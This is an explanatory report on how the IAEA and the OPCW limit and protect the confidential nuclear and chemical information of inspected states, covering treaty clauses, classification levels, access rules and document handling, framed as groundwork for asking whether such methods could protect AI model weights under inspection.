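# How the IAEA and the OPCW protect the secrets of the states they inspect, and whether their methods would protect AI models

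## What inspected states reveal and the duties that protect it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) run the two main standing systems of international weapons inspection. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OPCW inspectors check that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Inspectors enter fuel plants, chemical factories and sometimes military bases, where much of what they could see has no bearing on either treaty but would interest a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Governments therefore wrote limits on what inspectors may ask for and whom they may tell into the founding texts. Later sections examine whether these limits, and the techniques developed around them, would work for inspections of artificial intelligence, in which a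 model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its developer's training methods would have to stay secret.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA calls its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". Most states have accepted it through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The model for these agreements dates from 1972 and is known by its circular number, INFCIRC/153. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains its text.

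The method resembles a financial audit. A state divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", measures what enters, leaves and remains in each, and sends the figures to the agency along with design information on its facilities. Inspectors also take their own measurements. The agency then calculates how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and the margin of error. It uses seals and cameras to monitor the stocks between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

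Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors carry out ad hoc inspections to check the state's opening inventory or material about to cross a border, and routine inspections to check records and stocks at declared facilities. The IAEA may also seek a special inspection when it judges that information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA says gives it access to more information and locations. Visits under the protocol, called complementary access, can include places the state never declared. Through such visits in 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, the IAEA's Director General told its Board.

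Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the problem and informs all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, considers the Board's annual report and elects part of the Board. In June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance, a step that the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) called long overdue.

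### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans an entire class of weapon, so its inspectors visit stockpiles and weapons plants as well as civilian industry. Under Articles III to VI, states file initial and annual declarations covering any weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and factories that work with chemicals of concern. Each state also sets up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW (National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, India, *Information About the Convention*). Most inspections are routine visits to declared sites. A state party that suspects another of violating the convention may request a challenge inspection, which happens at short notice and can include undeclared sites. Inspectors also investigate alleged uses of chemical weapons.

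The OPCW's organs resemble the IAEA's. *Article VIII*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, establishes a Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member and meets each year; an Executive Council of 41 members, which supervises the work between sessions; and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, which carries out the inspections. When the Secretariat has a doubt about a state's compliance that it cannot settle with that state, it must tell the Council. The Council consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date. It can also inform all the parties, bring the case to the Conference and, if the case is grave and urgent, take it directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

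The OPCW shares states' declarations more widely than the IAEA does. Under the convention's annex on confidentiality, the Secretariat routinely gives every state party the others' declarations, so that each can check that the others are complying. INFCIRC/153 gives IAEA members outside the Board no comparable right to see another state's accounts.

### What there is to lose

An inspector who enters an ammunition depot to look for chemical shells may also learn military secrets, such as how many missiles are stored there and of what type. The same problem arises under nuclear safeguards when a state withdraws material from them for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 allows this under an arrangement with the IAEA, which must not involve any "classified knowledge of the military activity".

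Commercial secrets are more ordinary and far more numerous. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) gives as examples process flow diagrams and a detailed list of a firm's customers with the quantities sold to each. A rival could use the customer list immediately. National regulators weigh such losses too. Under its own rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a firm's competitive position and the country's commitment to cooperate with the IAEA when it decides whether to physically send information to the IAEA.

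Some of the information that inspected states reveal would help others build weapons. The working drawings of a gas centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, are commercially valuable to the company that owns them, but a leak could also help another government build a nuclear bomb. That harm would fall on other countries, whereas a government that publishes its own military secret, or a firm that publishes its own process, bears the harm itself. The treaty texts fit this case poorly because they treat confidentiality mainly as a right of the state that supplied the information. Under the CWC's annex, that state's express consent is enough to release any of it. The OPCW's policy comes closer to addressing the problem, since officials deciding what is confidential must also consider whether disclosure would give a person, firm or state a selective advantage.

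Inspectors are citizens of states that might want such information. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021) counts about 2,560 IAEA employees from over 125 countries, though only some of them work on safeguards. A well-known case supports the fear that inspection can serve espionage. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications.

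### Asking for little and showing enough

Both systems rest on two duties that are in tension. The agency must request only the information it needs and protect what it receives. The state must reveal enough to show that it is keeping its promise.

Under paragraph 13 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), a state may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. The OPCW's policy adds that a state may not use a confidential label to conceal non-compliance, and may not block information that the convention requires the Secretariat to pass to other members.

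The policy then sorts information by its relation to the convention. Some of it bears on compliance, and the state must provide it. Some does not, but the state shows it anyway to settle a doubt, or reveals it by accident. The rest has no bearing on compliance, and the state may use its rights under the convention to withhold it. The policy gives no test for telling relevant information from irrelevant. It leaves that judgement to the circumstances of each inspection, so the inspector and the host have to argue on site about things only the host has seen. The rules on managed access, the agreed limits on what inspectors see, exist to keep that argument manageable.

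Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 has much the same effect as the OPCW's ban on hiding a violation behind secrecy, though INFCIRC/153 never states the rule as directly. If the Board finds that the agency is *not able to verify* that no diversion has taken place, the Board may report the matter to the UN without proof of a diversion. A state that withholds too much therefore risks being reported even if it is innocent, although the Board must give it every reasonable chance to offer reassurance.

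The agency's yearly conclusions also depend on how much access states grant. For 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the IAEA's safeguards statement, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, whose evaluations were still under way, it could conclude this only about declared material. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 32 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. Only states that had granted more access received the fuller conclusion, though granting it did not guarantee that result.

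### The nuclear rules

The oldest of these duties is in the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956. Under Article VII.F, the Director General and the staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency or disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. Member states have a lighter duty under the same article to respect the staff's international character and not try to influence them. Iran's mission in Vienna invoked the clause as recently as October 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges end to double standards in IAEA’s implementation of its statute*.

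A duty on individual employees does little to limit what the agency itself may collect or publish. The IAEA set such limits in INFCIRC/66, its safeguards document of 1965, which it extended in 1966 and 1968. Paragraph 13 required the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and restricted access to them to the Director General and staff he authorised because their duties required it. Paragraph 14 barred the agency from passing safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for the Board and for staff who needed it. When reviewing a plant's design, the agency could require only the minimum information needed for the review. However, INFCIRC/66 covered only particular supplies, materials and plants, so a state could keep the rest of its nuclear industry outside the document's scope.

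INFCIRC/153 covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material and keeps the older protections with some changes. Paragraph 5 now requires the agency to take every precaution to protect "other confidential information" as well as commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information on a state only to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, and only as far as the agency's own responsibilities require. INFCIRC/66 allowed the Board to publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own decision, but under INFCIRC/153 the states directly concerned must consent to the publication of even summarised information.

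Paragraph 8 contains the rule of minimum information. It also lets a state ask the agency to examine design information the state regards as particularly sensitive on the state's own premises. The state doesn't have to send the document to Vienna, as long as inspectors can return to examine it again. The chemical rules include the same arrangement.

Paragraph 9 puts duties on both the agency and the state. The agency must obtain the state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, propose someone else if the state objects, and arrange visits so as to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. The state must take the steps needed for inspectors to do their job effectively. If its repeated refusals of inspectors impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The consent rule gives a state some protection against an inspector it believes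 is a spy. It also lets a state with something to hide reject an inspector it finds too capable, and referral to the Board is the only check on this in paragraph 9.

Neither Article VII.F nor paragraph 5 binds the governments on the Board to secrecy, though paragraph 5 limits what the agency may give them.

### How the chemical rules took shape

The negotiators who drafted the CWC in Geneva could draw on the IAEA's experience. Greco (1991) reviewed that experience in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, while the talks were still under way. He found the few allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff not very significant. He was more concerned that too strict a confidentiality regime could hamper the openness on which confidence in a treaty depends.

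He also doubted how far the nuclear model would apply to the CWC. IAEA accountancy covered plutonium, thorium and uranium, which are easier to detect because they are radioactive, whereas the CWC would cover a very large number of substances and require a wide range of equipment to find them. Inspectors would have to search more places, and more thoroughly. Greco reported a widely shared view that the CWC could carry a higher risk of losing confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement.

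Chemical companies shared the worry. The main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for business information, and their representatives met the negotiators regularly. They strongly favoured detailed agreements for individual plants, because these could settle what was confidential at each site before any inspection. Sweden thought the agreements too costly and proposed to drop them, but the final annex provides for them. It requires them to cover the areas open to inspectors, the storage of confidential papers on site, sampling and analysis, access to records, and the use of instruments.

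Governments had military sites to protect. Some developing countries were reluctant to accept the more intrusive inspections, and Greco saw a growing tendency in Washington to want a limited right of refusal when another state asked for an inspection. Several states ran trial inspections on their own territory. Britain held four at military facilities and concluded that inspectors could check even a site that stored nuclear weapons without learning its secrets, if they chose at random which parts to enter. The United States used two trials to test an East German idea that inspections should begin with the least intrusive steps and go further only if the results justified it. The trials were fair evidence that a cooperative host could protect its secrets and still satisfy an inspector, but they offered much less evidence about a host with something to hide, because the governments were testing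 their own procedures on their own sites.

France had proposed in 1989 putting the treaty's confidentiality rules in a separate annex. A draft of the annex existed by late 1991, but Greco thought it patchy. It had vague provisions on breaches, little on what governments should do with information they received, and no role for private companies. The chairman of the negotiating committee circulated a complete text in August 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The convention entered into force in 1997.

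### The convention's rules and whom they bind

Article VIII(5) requires the OPCW as an organisation to inspect in the least intrusive manner that still allows it to do the job on time, to request only the information it needs, and to take every precaution to protect what it learns about "civil and military activities and facilities". Both IAEA documents had already used the phrase "every precaution", but neither expressly mentioned military activities. The addition matches the wider reach of chemical inspections.

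Article VII(6) requires each state party to treat as confidential any information it receives in confidence from the OPCW, give it special handling, and use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. The IAEA paragraphs place no such duty on recipients. The OPCW has a greater need for this duty because so many governments receive its declarations.

The Confidentiality Annex turns these two articles into working rules, in four parts.

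Part A covers information. It binds the OPCW and above all the Director-General, who has primary responsibility for protecting confidential material and must report on it to the Conference every year. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the convention. A company whose plant is inspected cannot claim protection directly and depends on its government to do so. Part A also requires a classification system, for which the OPCW later adopted three levels, and restricts access within the organisation to those who need to know. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site may stay locked up there. The last paragraph of Part A requires governments to respect the confidentiality level set for information they receive and to explain, if asked, how they handle it.

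Part B sets rules for staff. Each job description must specify what confidential information, if any, the post requires. Inspectors may request only the information their mandate calls for, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the ban on disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people continues after they leave with no stated end. States also get at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about them.

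Part C applies during the visit and binds both sides. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The team must consider any proposals the host makes, at any stage of the inspection, for protecting them, and must work as unobtrusively as the task allows. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the Secretariat must put the report into a less sensitive form before anyone outside the Secretariat and the inspected state receives it.

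Part D of the annex covers breaches of confidentiality. The Director-General must investigate promptly when he sees sufficient indication of a violation, or when a state party alleges a breach. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. States must cooperate with him as far as they can. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW, but under the annex the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a government or company that loses a secret this way cannot claim compensation from it.

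## The OPCW's three classification levels and how classified information is handled

The Confidentiality Annex leaves most details of day-to-day document handling to the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, which the member states adopted in 1997 and amended in 2005 and 2017. The policy divides confidential information into three levels according to the harm a leak would do, and sets handling rules for each level.

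### The three levels

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a firm, a government body or a citizen | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence; less sensitive internal working papers |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports and plans; agreements on how to inspect a particular plant; unpublished technical information about production; general information about sales and costs |
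| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the same interests, or to the convention's aims and purpose | Samples and the results of their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; detailed customer lists |

Each label begins with "OPCW" so that nobody confuses it with a national marking.

The tests leave much to judgement because Part V of the policy, which contains them, does not define the boundary between substantial and serious damage. Officials therefore have to work largely from the examples, in which more specific information generally gets a higher level. General information about a firm's sales is usually Protected, but a list of its customers with the amount each one bought is usually Highly Protected. Technical information about a product is usually Protected, but the exact settings of the process that makes it would normally be Highly Protected.

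Annual declarations appear among the examples for all three levels. The state that files a declaration chooses its level, and declarations differ enough in content to justify any of them. One state may have to declare old chemical shells, while another has only ordinary factories to report. At the end of 2024 the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial facilities, 4,617 of them in its broadest category, plants that make organic chemicals for permitted purposes. A state with a few such plants might reasonably mark its declaration Restricted. Another state might choose Highly Protected because its declaration reveals the output of a single firm with one large competitor.

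Only the test for Highly Protected mentions the convention's aims and purpose. Instructions for making a nerve agent would meet that test even if a leak would not harm the state that supplied them. But the supplying state chooses the label. If it marked the instructions Restricted, senior officials could ask it to reconsider, and OPCW staff could put a higher label on their own papers based on them. The original would keep the state's label until the state agreed in writing to change it.

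### Who sets the level, and for how long

A state chooses the classification level of the information it supplies, and the criteria in Part V are only guidance. When OPCW staff write a confidential document, the author assigns a provisional level and the Director-General or his delegate assigns the final one.

If a government sends a document that looks confidential but has no marking, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and must promptly ask the government to confirm, change or remove it. The rule is stricter during inspections, when an inspector who sees or hears sensitive confidential information without a label must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies something else. That seems a sensible default, since an inspector cannot easily judge during a visit how much a secret matters to the state, and the state can lower the level later.

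A report that draws on confidential sources must be classified at least as high as the most sensitive one, unless the state concerned agrees to a lower level. It may need a higher level than any of its sources, because combined figures can reveal more than each does alone. The author can mark each paragraph with its own level or put the confidential parts in an annex, so that the rest is easier to share later.

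A classification level lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit when it supplies the information. The Secretariat cannot lower or remove the level without the state's written consent, even when the information appears in a document that OPCW staff wrote. If the state asks for a change, the Secretariat must make it, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with the state.

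A declassified document can be published only if the Director-General separately approves its release. The Director-General can approve the release of unclassified material only if it is general information about how the convention is working, facts about the organisation, or information about a state that has requested or agreed to its release. Ukraine made such a request in 2024, after reporting a chemical incident near the front line. Two laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected, and the Secretariat then published its full report, according to the OPCW.

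Confidential information can also leave the organisation without becoming public, for instance when the Executive Council takes a case to the UN Security Council. If the state concerned has neither requested nor agreed to the disclosure, the Executive Council or the Conference must approve it. The Director-General, who drafts the proposal, must also obtain the state's written consent, which the state may not withhold to escape its obligations under the convention. The policy does not settle whether the Executive Council could go ahead if the state still refused.

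The organisation that receives the information must be able to protect it, and the Director-General must agree the handling arrangements with that organisation. For example, under a 2018 Conference decision, the OPCW team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria shares information with a UN body that helps to investigate and prosecute serious crimes committed there. A memorandum between the two organisations covers access, storage and handling.

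### Why the level does not decide who may read a document

A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it. People may read it if they need it for their work or if the convention entitles them to see it.

Paragraph 2(b) of the Confidentiality Annex entitles every state party to the other states' declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the convention requires the Secretariat to send to all members. Under the policy, this entitlement counts as an "unquestionable need to know", so the Secretariat must provide the data whatever their classification level, and staff do not need new internal approval each time. A Highly Protected declaration may therefore have more readers, spread across many foreign ministries, than a Restricted working paper that only a handful of OPCW employees see.

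The OPCW's report for 2024 illustrates the difference. Eight states have declared chemical weapons since the convention took effect, and one of them has asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected. The public report names the other seven and calls this one only "a State Party". Paragraph 2(b) still gives every other member a right to that state's declarations.

The highest label therefore does little for a company that mainly fears a foreign government, because it doesn't keep declared figures from that government, but only obliges it to guard them closely. As a rule, governments must protect OPCW information at least as well as their own comparable documents, so the quality of protection varies from country to country. On request, a government must explain how it has handled the information and name the individuals who have received it. Unless the Director-General has grounds to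 investigate a breach, he largely has to rely on that account.

Other information does not go to all members automatically. If one state needs confidential details about another for a specific purpose, such as resolving a doubt about compliance, the Director-General or a single senior official acting for him must confirm the need. The state that supplied the information, or the state it concerns, must also agree.

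### Access within the Secretariat

An OPCW employee can see Protected or Highly Protected material only if a senior official identifies the particular duties that require it. Seniority alone does not give an employee access to any confidential document. For Highly Protected material, the scope of access must also be set out in writing, case by case. The Director-General makes the final decision on who needs to know what.

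An employee who compares one state's declared exports with another's declared imports, for example, needs both states' figures but no details of how either factory works. This is a substantial job, since states declared 807 transfers of listed chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them showed discrepancies.

The Secretariat keeps a register of the employees who regularly see confidential information about each state. A state receives 30 days' notice before another employee gains such access, including through a change of staff or duties. A government that distrusts the employee therefore has time to complain, but the notice does not give it the right to veto the access.

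Managers must consider an employee's record on protecting confidential information when they assess performance. Outside experts and laboratories must accept secrecy agreements, as employees do, and these bind each individual who receives the information. The Director-General, or the one senior official he has delegated this task to, must authorise their access, and the Secretariat must tell the state concerned. A recipient who wants to pass the information to another outsider needs further written permission.

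The Secretariat must record who has had access to each confidential document, with the date and time. A person who wants to copy a Highly Protected document normally needs the consent of a senior colleague, and must number every copy. On the classified computer network, users log on and off individually so that nobody can work under a colleague's name, and regular audits check who has opened confidential files. When staff destroy confidential material, they must register the destruction and follow a procedure for having it witnessed. These records cannot stop authorised employees from repeating what they have read, but they shorten the list of suspects after a leak.

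The Secretariat also files information about a declared or inspected facility under a code, so that the file does not directly identify the plant. It is required to do this only as far as effective verification allows. The code gives little protection against industry specialists, who might recognise a plant from its product and capacity.

The building needs protection too. In late 2021, intruders damaged OPCW premises, slightly injured a member of the security staff and breached the secure area. The Director-General informed member states in a note of 6 December. He later wrote that states' confidential information had "fortunately" remained protected, and that he had set aside €810,000 to start reinforcing the building's weakest points (OPCW, 2023).

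### Sending documents to The Hague and back

In a supplement to its Declarations Handbook, the OPCW (2008) asked National Authorities not to send classified material by email, post, courier or fax. Instead, an accredited representative had to make an appointment and bring the document to a particular room at headquarters. Two staff members checked the representative's OPCW identity card, and the Secretariat issued a signed receipt. When the Secretariat had something for a government, it faxed a notice that "a document" was ready, omitting the title if that was also confidential, and a representative came to collect it. Each state received one copy of any confidential paper for a meeting of the Council or the Conference, and OPCW staff were not allowed to make a second.

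States can now use an electronic channel, the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX). By the end of 2024 it had 126 active users from 66 of the 193 states parties. That year 102 states filed declarations of their past activities, so at least 36 of them had no active SIX user at the end of the year and presumably still used another channel. For every channel, the policy requires procedures to ensure that the document reaches its destination, that only authorised users can read it, and that the recipient can verify that the sender is authorised.

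The OPCW's 2008 supplement let each state choose how to deliver its information, just as the policy lets it choose the classification level. If a government sends a classified declaration by ordinary email, the Secretariat will protect it once it arrives but cannot guarantee that nobody read it on the way.

### Four documents from one plant

Some chemicals with civilian uses could also serve as ingredients for a weapon, and the convention places many of them on a list called Schedule 2. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection.

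The company reports its output to the National Authority, which includes the figures in the state's annual declaration and marks the declaration Protected. An official representative delivers it by hand or sends it through SIX. The unit that receives it registers its arrival, checks the marking and files the plant's data under a code. Staff who evaluate declarations can then open the file, leaving a record each time. Other governments can also obtain the declaration. Because it is Protected, the Secretariat records how many copies it makes and who receives them.

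When inspectors visit the plant, they ask for the process flow diagram, which shows how materials move through the equipment. The diagram is a standard example of Highly Protected information. Inspectors usually study it at the plant and leave it locked up there, in which case the Secretariat never receives it and so never classifies it. The inspectors must still protect what they have seen as strictly as Highly Protected information. If the state allows them to take a copy away, the copy carries the label the state has chosen. If that label is Highly Protected, nobody in The Hague may open the copy without written authority covering it.

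The inspectors may also take a sample, as they did in six industrial inspections in 2024. Both the sample and the results of its analysis are usually Highly Protected. Outside laboratories must sign secrecy agreements before the Secretariat sends them the sample, because a chemical mixture can reveal more about a company's process than the inspectors need to know. Afterwards the laboratories destroy or return the sample, and the state learns which. The result stays in the Secretariat's files. An inspection report is normally Protected, but one that quotes a Highly Protected result must also be Highly Protected unless the state agrees to a lower level.

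The rules for handling the customer list depend on why the inspectors saw it. If they noticed it on a desk, they may not write down the names or mention them even to other members of the team. If a camera recorded it by accident, the team must return the recording to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision. If the company showed the list deliberately, to prove that several tonnes of the chemical went to paint manufacturers, it would be Highly Protected unless the state chose another level. A copy could then leave the plant only if the state consented or had received a copy too. In The Hague, the Secretariat would keep it among the plant's coded records, with no date for declassification unless the state had set one. The company might have been able to settle the same doubt with a table of total sales by region, which would have needed only a Protected label.

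### Annual reports and audits

Part X of the policy lists what the Director-General's annual confidentiality report to the Conference should cover. The list includes the estimated number of confidential items that the Secretariat received, produced, stored and passed on, the number of clearances it granted, and any losses or alleged breaches. The estimates need not distinguish between the three levels, so a report could cover everything on the list without showing what share of the material is Highly Protected.

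The OPCW carried out 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial facilities, according to its general report for that year. In 108 of the industrial inspections, it recommended that the state add information to its declarations, so one visit can lead to more paperwork about the same plant. The Secretariat is also rebuilding the software that handles industry declarations. At the end of 2024, it estimated that the project was 40 per cent complete, with delivery due at the end of 2026. If the new software substantially affects the security of confidential information, the Director-General's annual report must also cover that.

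The Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality regime, while a separate Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises the handling of documents. The policy requires this separation so that nobody audits their own work. But both offices belong to the Secretariat, and the Director-General supervises both the audits and the rules that the auditors check. This arrangement is suited to catching careless staff, but it is a weaker check on the Director-General's own decisions about access.

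### Do states classify too much?

These rules let a state choose a high level without justifying it, and make that level hard for anyone else to lower. The label lasts indefinitely by default and also applies to other documents that draw on the same information. A cautious official in a National Authority will rarely get into trouble for marking a routine declaration Highly Protected. If many officials did this, OPCW staff would spend their time on written authorisations and numbered copies, and the label would no longer show them which papers needed the most care.

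Over-classification does less damage at the OPCW than it would in an organisation where each level had its own set of permitted readers, because a high label does not stop anyone from using the information to check compliance. Other member states still receive a declaration marked Highly Protected, and OPCW staff who need it for their work can still obtain it. States also have less reason to over-classify than they might elsewhere, because even unclassified information is not made public until they consent. The OPCW stressed this to National Authorities in 2008 and added that the Secretariat strictly controls unclassified information too.

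The safeguards against excessive classification are weaker. States "should" take the criteria into account, but nobody can overrule their choice of level. Other governments and senior OPCW officials may request a lower level if they have a clear operational need, and the state that supplied the information may refuse. The Director-General may also write to governments periodically for permission to declassify old records, but they have little to gain from agreeing. The OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023, yet it still withheld the eighth state's name in its report on 2024. The policy does not require that state to explain its request for anonymity, though it may have good reasons.

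## How the IAEA keeps and shares safeguards information

The IAEA's Statute and safeguards agreements contain general duties of confidentiality. The detailed rules are in internal instructions and in papers that the Secretariat wrote and the Board of Governors approved. Most of these are not public, so a company that enriches uranium has to ask its government how the IAEA will handle its information. The IAEA has no equivalent of the OPCW's treaty annex on confidentiality or its published policy, which a pesticide company can read to find out how the OPCW will handle its process flow diagram.

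### Article 15 of the Additional Protocol

The nearest IAEA equivalent to the CWC's annex is Article 15 of the model Additional Protocol, which a committee of the Board negotiated in 1996 and 1997. The protocol would require states to reveal much more than before, for instance about nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and many of them wanted better protection in return. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the Secretariat's first draft had no article on confidentiality and relied on paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153. Mexico asked for such an article in March 1996, and the third draft included a single sentence requiring a "stringent regime".

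In July Japan objected that this sentence provided no means of protection, whereas the CWC had an annex on the subject. The Secretariat agreed to add detail but argued that the practical measures should stay outside the protocol because they would need constant updating. The committee followed this advice.

The final article requires the agency to maintain a stringent regime that effectively protects commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include principles and measures for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

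Article 15 also covers confidential information that the agency learns outside the protocol. Britain proposed cutting the phrase that makes this clear, but Germany, Iran, the United States and others wanted the same protection for information from the older agreements. At the end of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency should protect those 47 states' information under the same regime, although they cannot invoke Article 15.

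Several governments had wanted firmer guarantees. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the article to specify the agency's responsibility if it failed to protect information, and South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules. The final text includes none of these proposals and leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide who should act after a breach, and how.

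The Secretariat had a good reason to keep procedures out of the protocol, since computer security rules from 1997 would be badly out of date by now, but this does not explain why the procedures are unpublished. The OPCW also keeps its detailed rules outside the treaty and has amended them twice, yet anyone can read them. It makes sense to keep the layout of an alarm system secret, but it is harder to see how a thief would benefit from knowing the criteria for classifying a document or the steps for investigating a leak.

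### The Board papers of 1997

Two Board papers describe the regime that Article 15 requires. The Secretariat submitted the first, GOV/2897, in February 1997, before the protocol was final. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Board "generally endorsed" it in March, but members suggested improvements and widely supported consulting a group of experts. The experts met that November under an Australian chairman, Steven McIntosh, and the Board then adopted a supplement, GOV/2959. The agency still cited both papers in 2025 as the description of its regime.

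Neither paper appears to be publicly available in full. The main public account of their contents is a note by Iran, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to Iran, a state may ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not declassify it without the state's consent. Iran also quotes a passage on the agency's general task of spreading knowledge about peaceful nuclear energy, to which safeguards are an exception. The passage raises the question of how much safeguards information needs protection, but Iran does not quote the answer.

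Iran cited the papers to support a complaint about leaks, so it had a reason to choose passages that favour inspected states. Its summary also leaves unclear who makes the final decision on classification. A right to *request* classification may be weaker than the OPCW's rule, which lets the state choose the level.

### Classification and access

The agency's 2025 report describes extra protection for the "higher" classification levels, but does not name the levels or define the harm that each should prevent. Papers for the Board carry a separate marking, such as "Restricted Distribution", which governs who receives them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is marked both "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", although the blog Arms Control Law hosts a copy. The paper describes in more detail than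 the 2025 report how the Department of Safeguards protects its files.

Those files contain states' declarations, inspection results, and material from open sources such as scientific journals and satellite images. They also hold a small amount of information from governments about other governments. For each state with a safeguards agreement, a "state evaluation group" of specialists, led by a country officer, studies all of this together. The need-to-know rule of INFCIRC/153 applies to these files too.

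A group's division then reviews its evaluation, and the division's director clears it. The evaluation goes through a departmental committee, its subcommittee and a quality check. Each year, the agency also appoints temporary teams to review the evaluations of selected states. Many people outside the group may therefore read its assessment of a state's nuclear programme.

Analysts look for a hidden programme by comparing sources, so the agency cannot easily keep each piece of information separate. The IAEA's 2014 paper accordingly lists better access for staff who work together as an aim of information security, alongside confidentiality and protection against tampering. With this access, a dishonest member of an evaluation group could reveal far more about a country than an inspector who had visited only one of its plants.

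Analysts can test environmental samples without knowing where they came from. Inspectors wipe surfaces to collect tiny traces of nuclear material, and guidelines from the 1990s keep these samples anonymous throughout the analysis. By June 1997, inspectors had taken initial samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. With so few enrichment plants, an expert might sometimes have guessed where a sample came from, even without a name on it.

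Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors examine the most sensitive design information in the state, so it may never enter the IAEA's files. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the procedure for American companies in *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. A company must identify the document or passage it does not want physically transferred and give full reasons. If the NRC agrees, it chooses where the IAEA can examine the information. Where the safeguards agreements allow, the NRC can also decide that the IAEA may not examine certain information at all.

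### What staff promise

Everyone who works for the agency must sign a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any agency information, and another when they leave. According to Iran's 2021 note, departing staff must also affirm that they have kept no confidential Department of Safeguards documents.

The note quotes Staff Regulation 1.06, which forbids staff to give any person or government unpublished information they know through their position, except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. Staff may not use the information for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continue indefinitely after they leave.

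The agency has much less power over former staff. During the negotiations on Article 15, Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors. Germany proposed making a breach of confidentiality a matter for national law in every member state, but the protocol does not require this. Whether a former inspector faces prosecution therefore probably depends on where they live.

### Computers, safes and backup sites

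States can send their declarations through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the agency launched in 2017. By the end of June 2025, 127 states had joined it. The portal accepts accounts of nuclear material, declarations under the Additional Protocol and questionnaires about facility design, and it logs the exchanges. Some cameras and radiation sensors also send their data directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office, so inspectors do not have to collect it at the plant.

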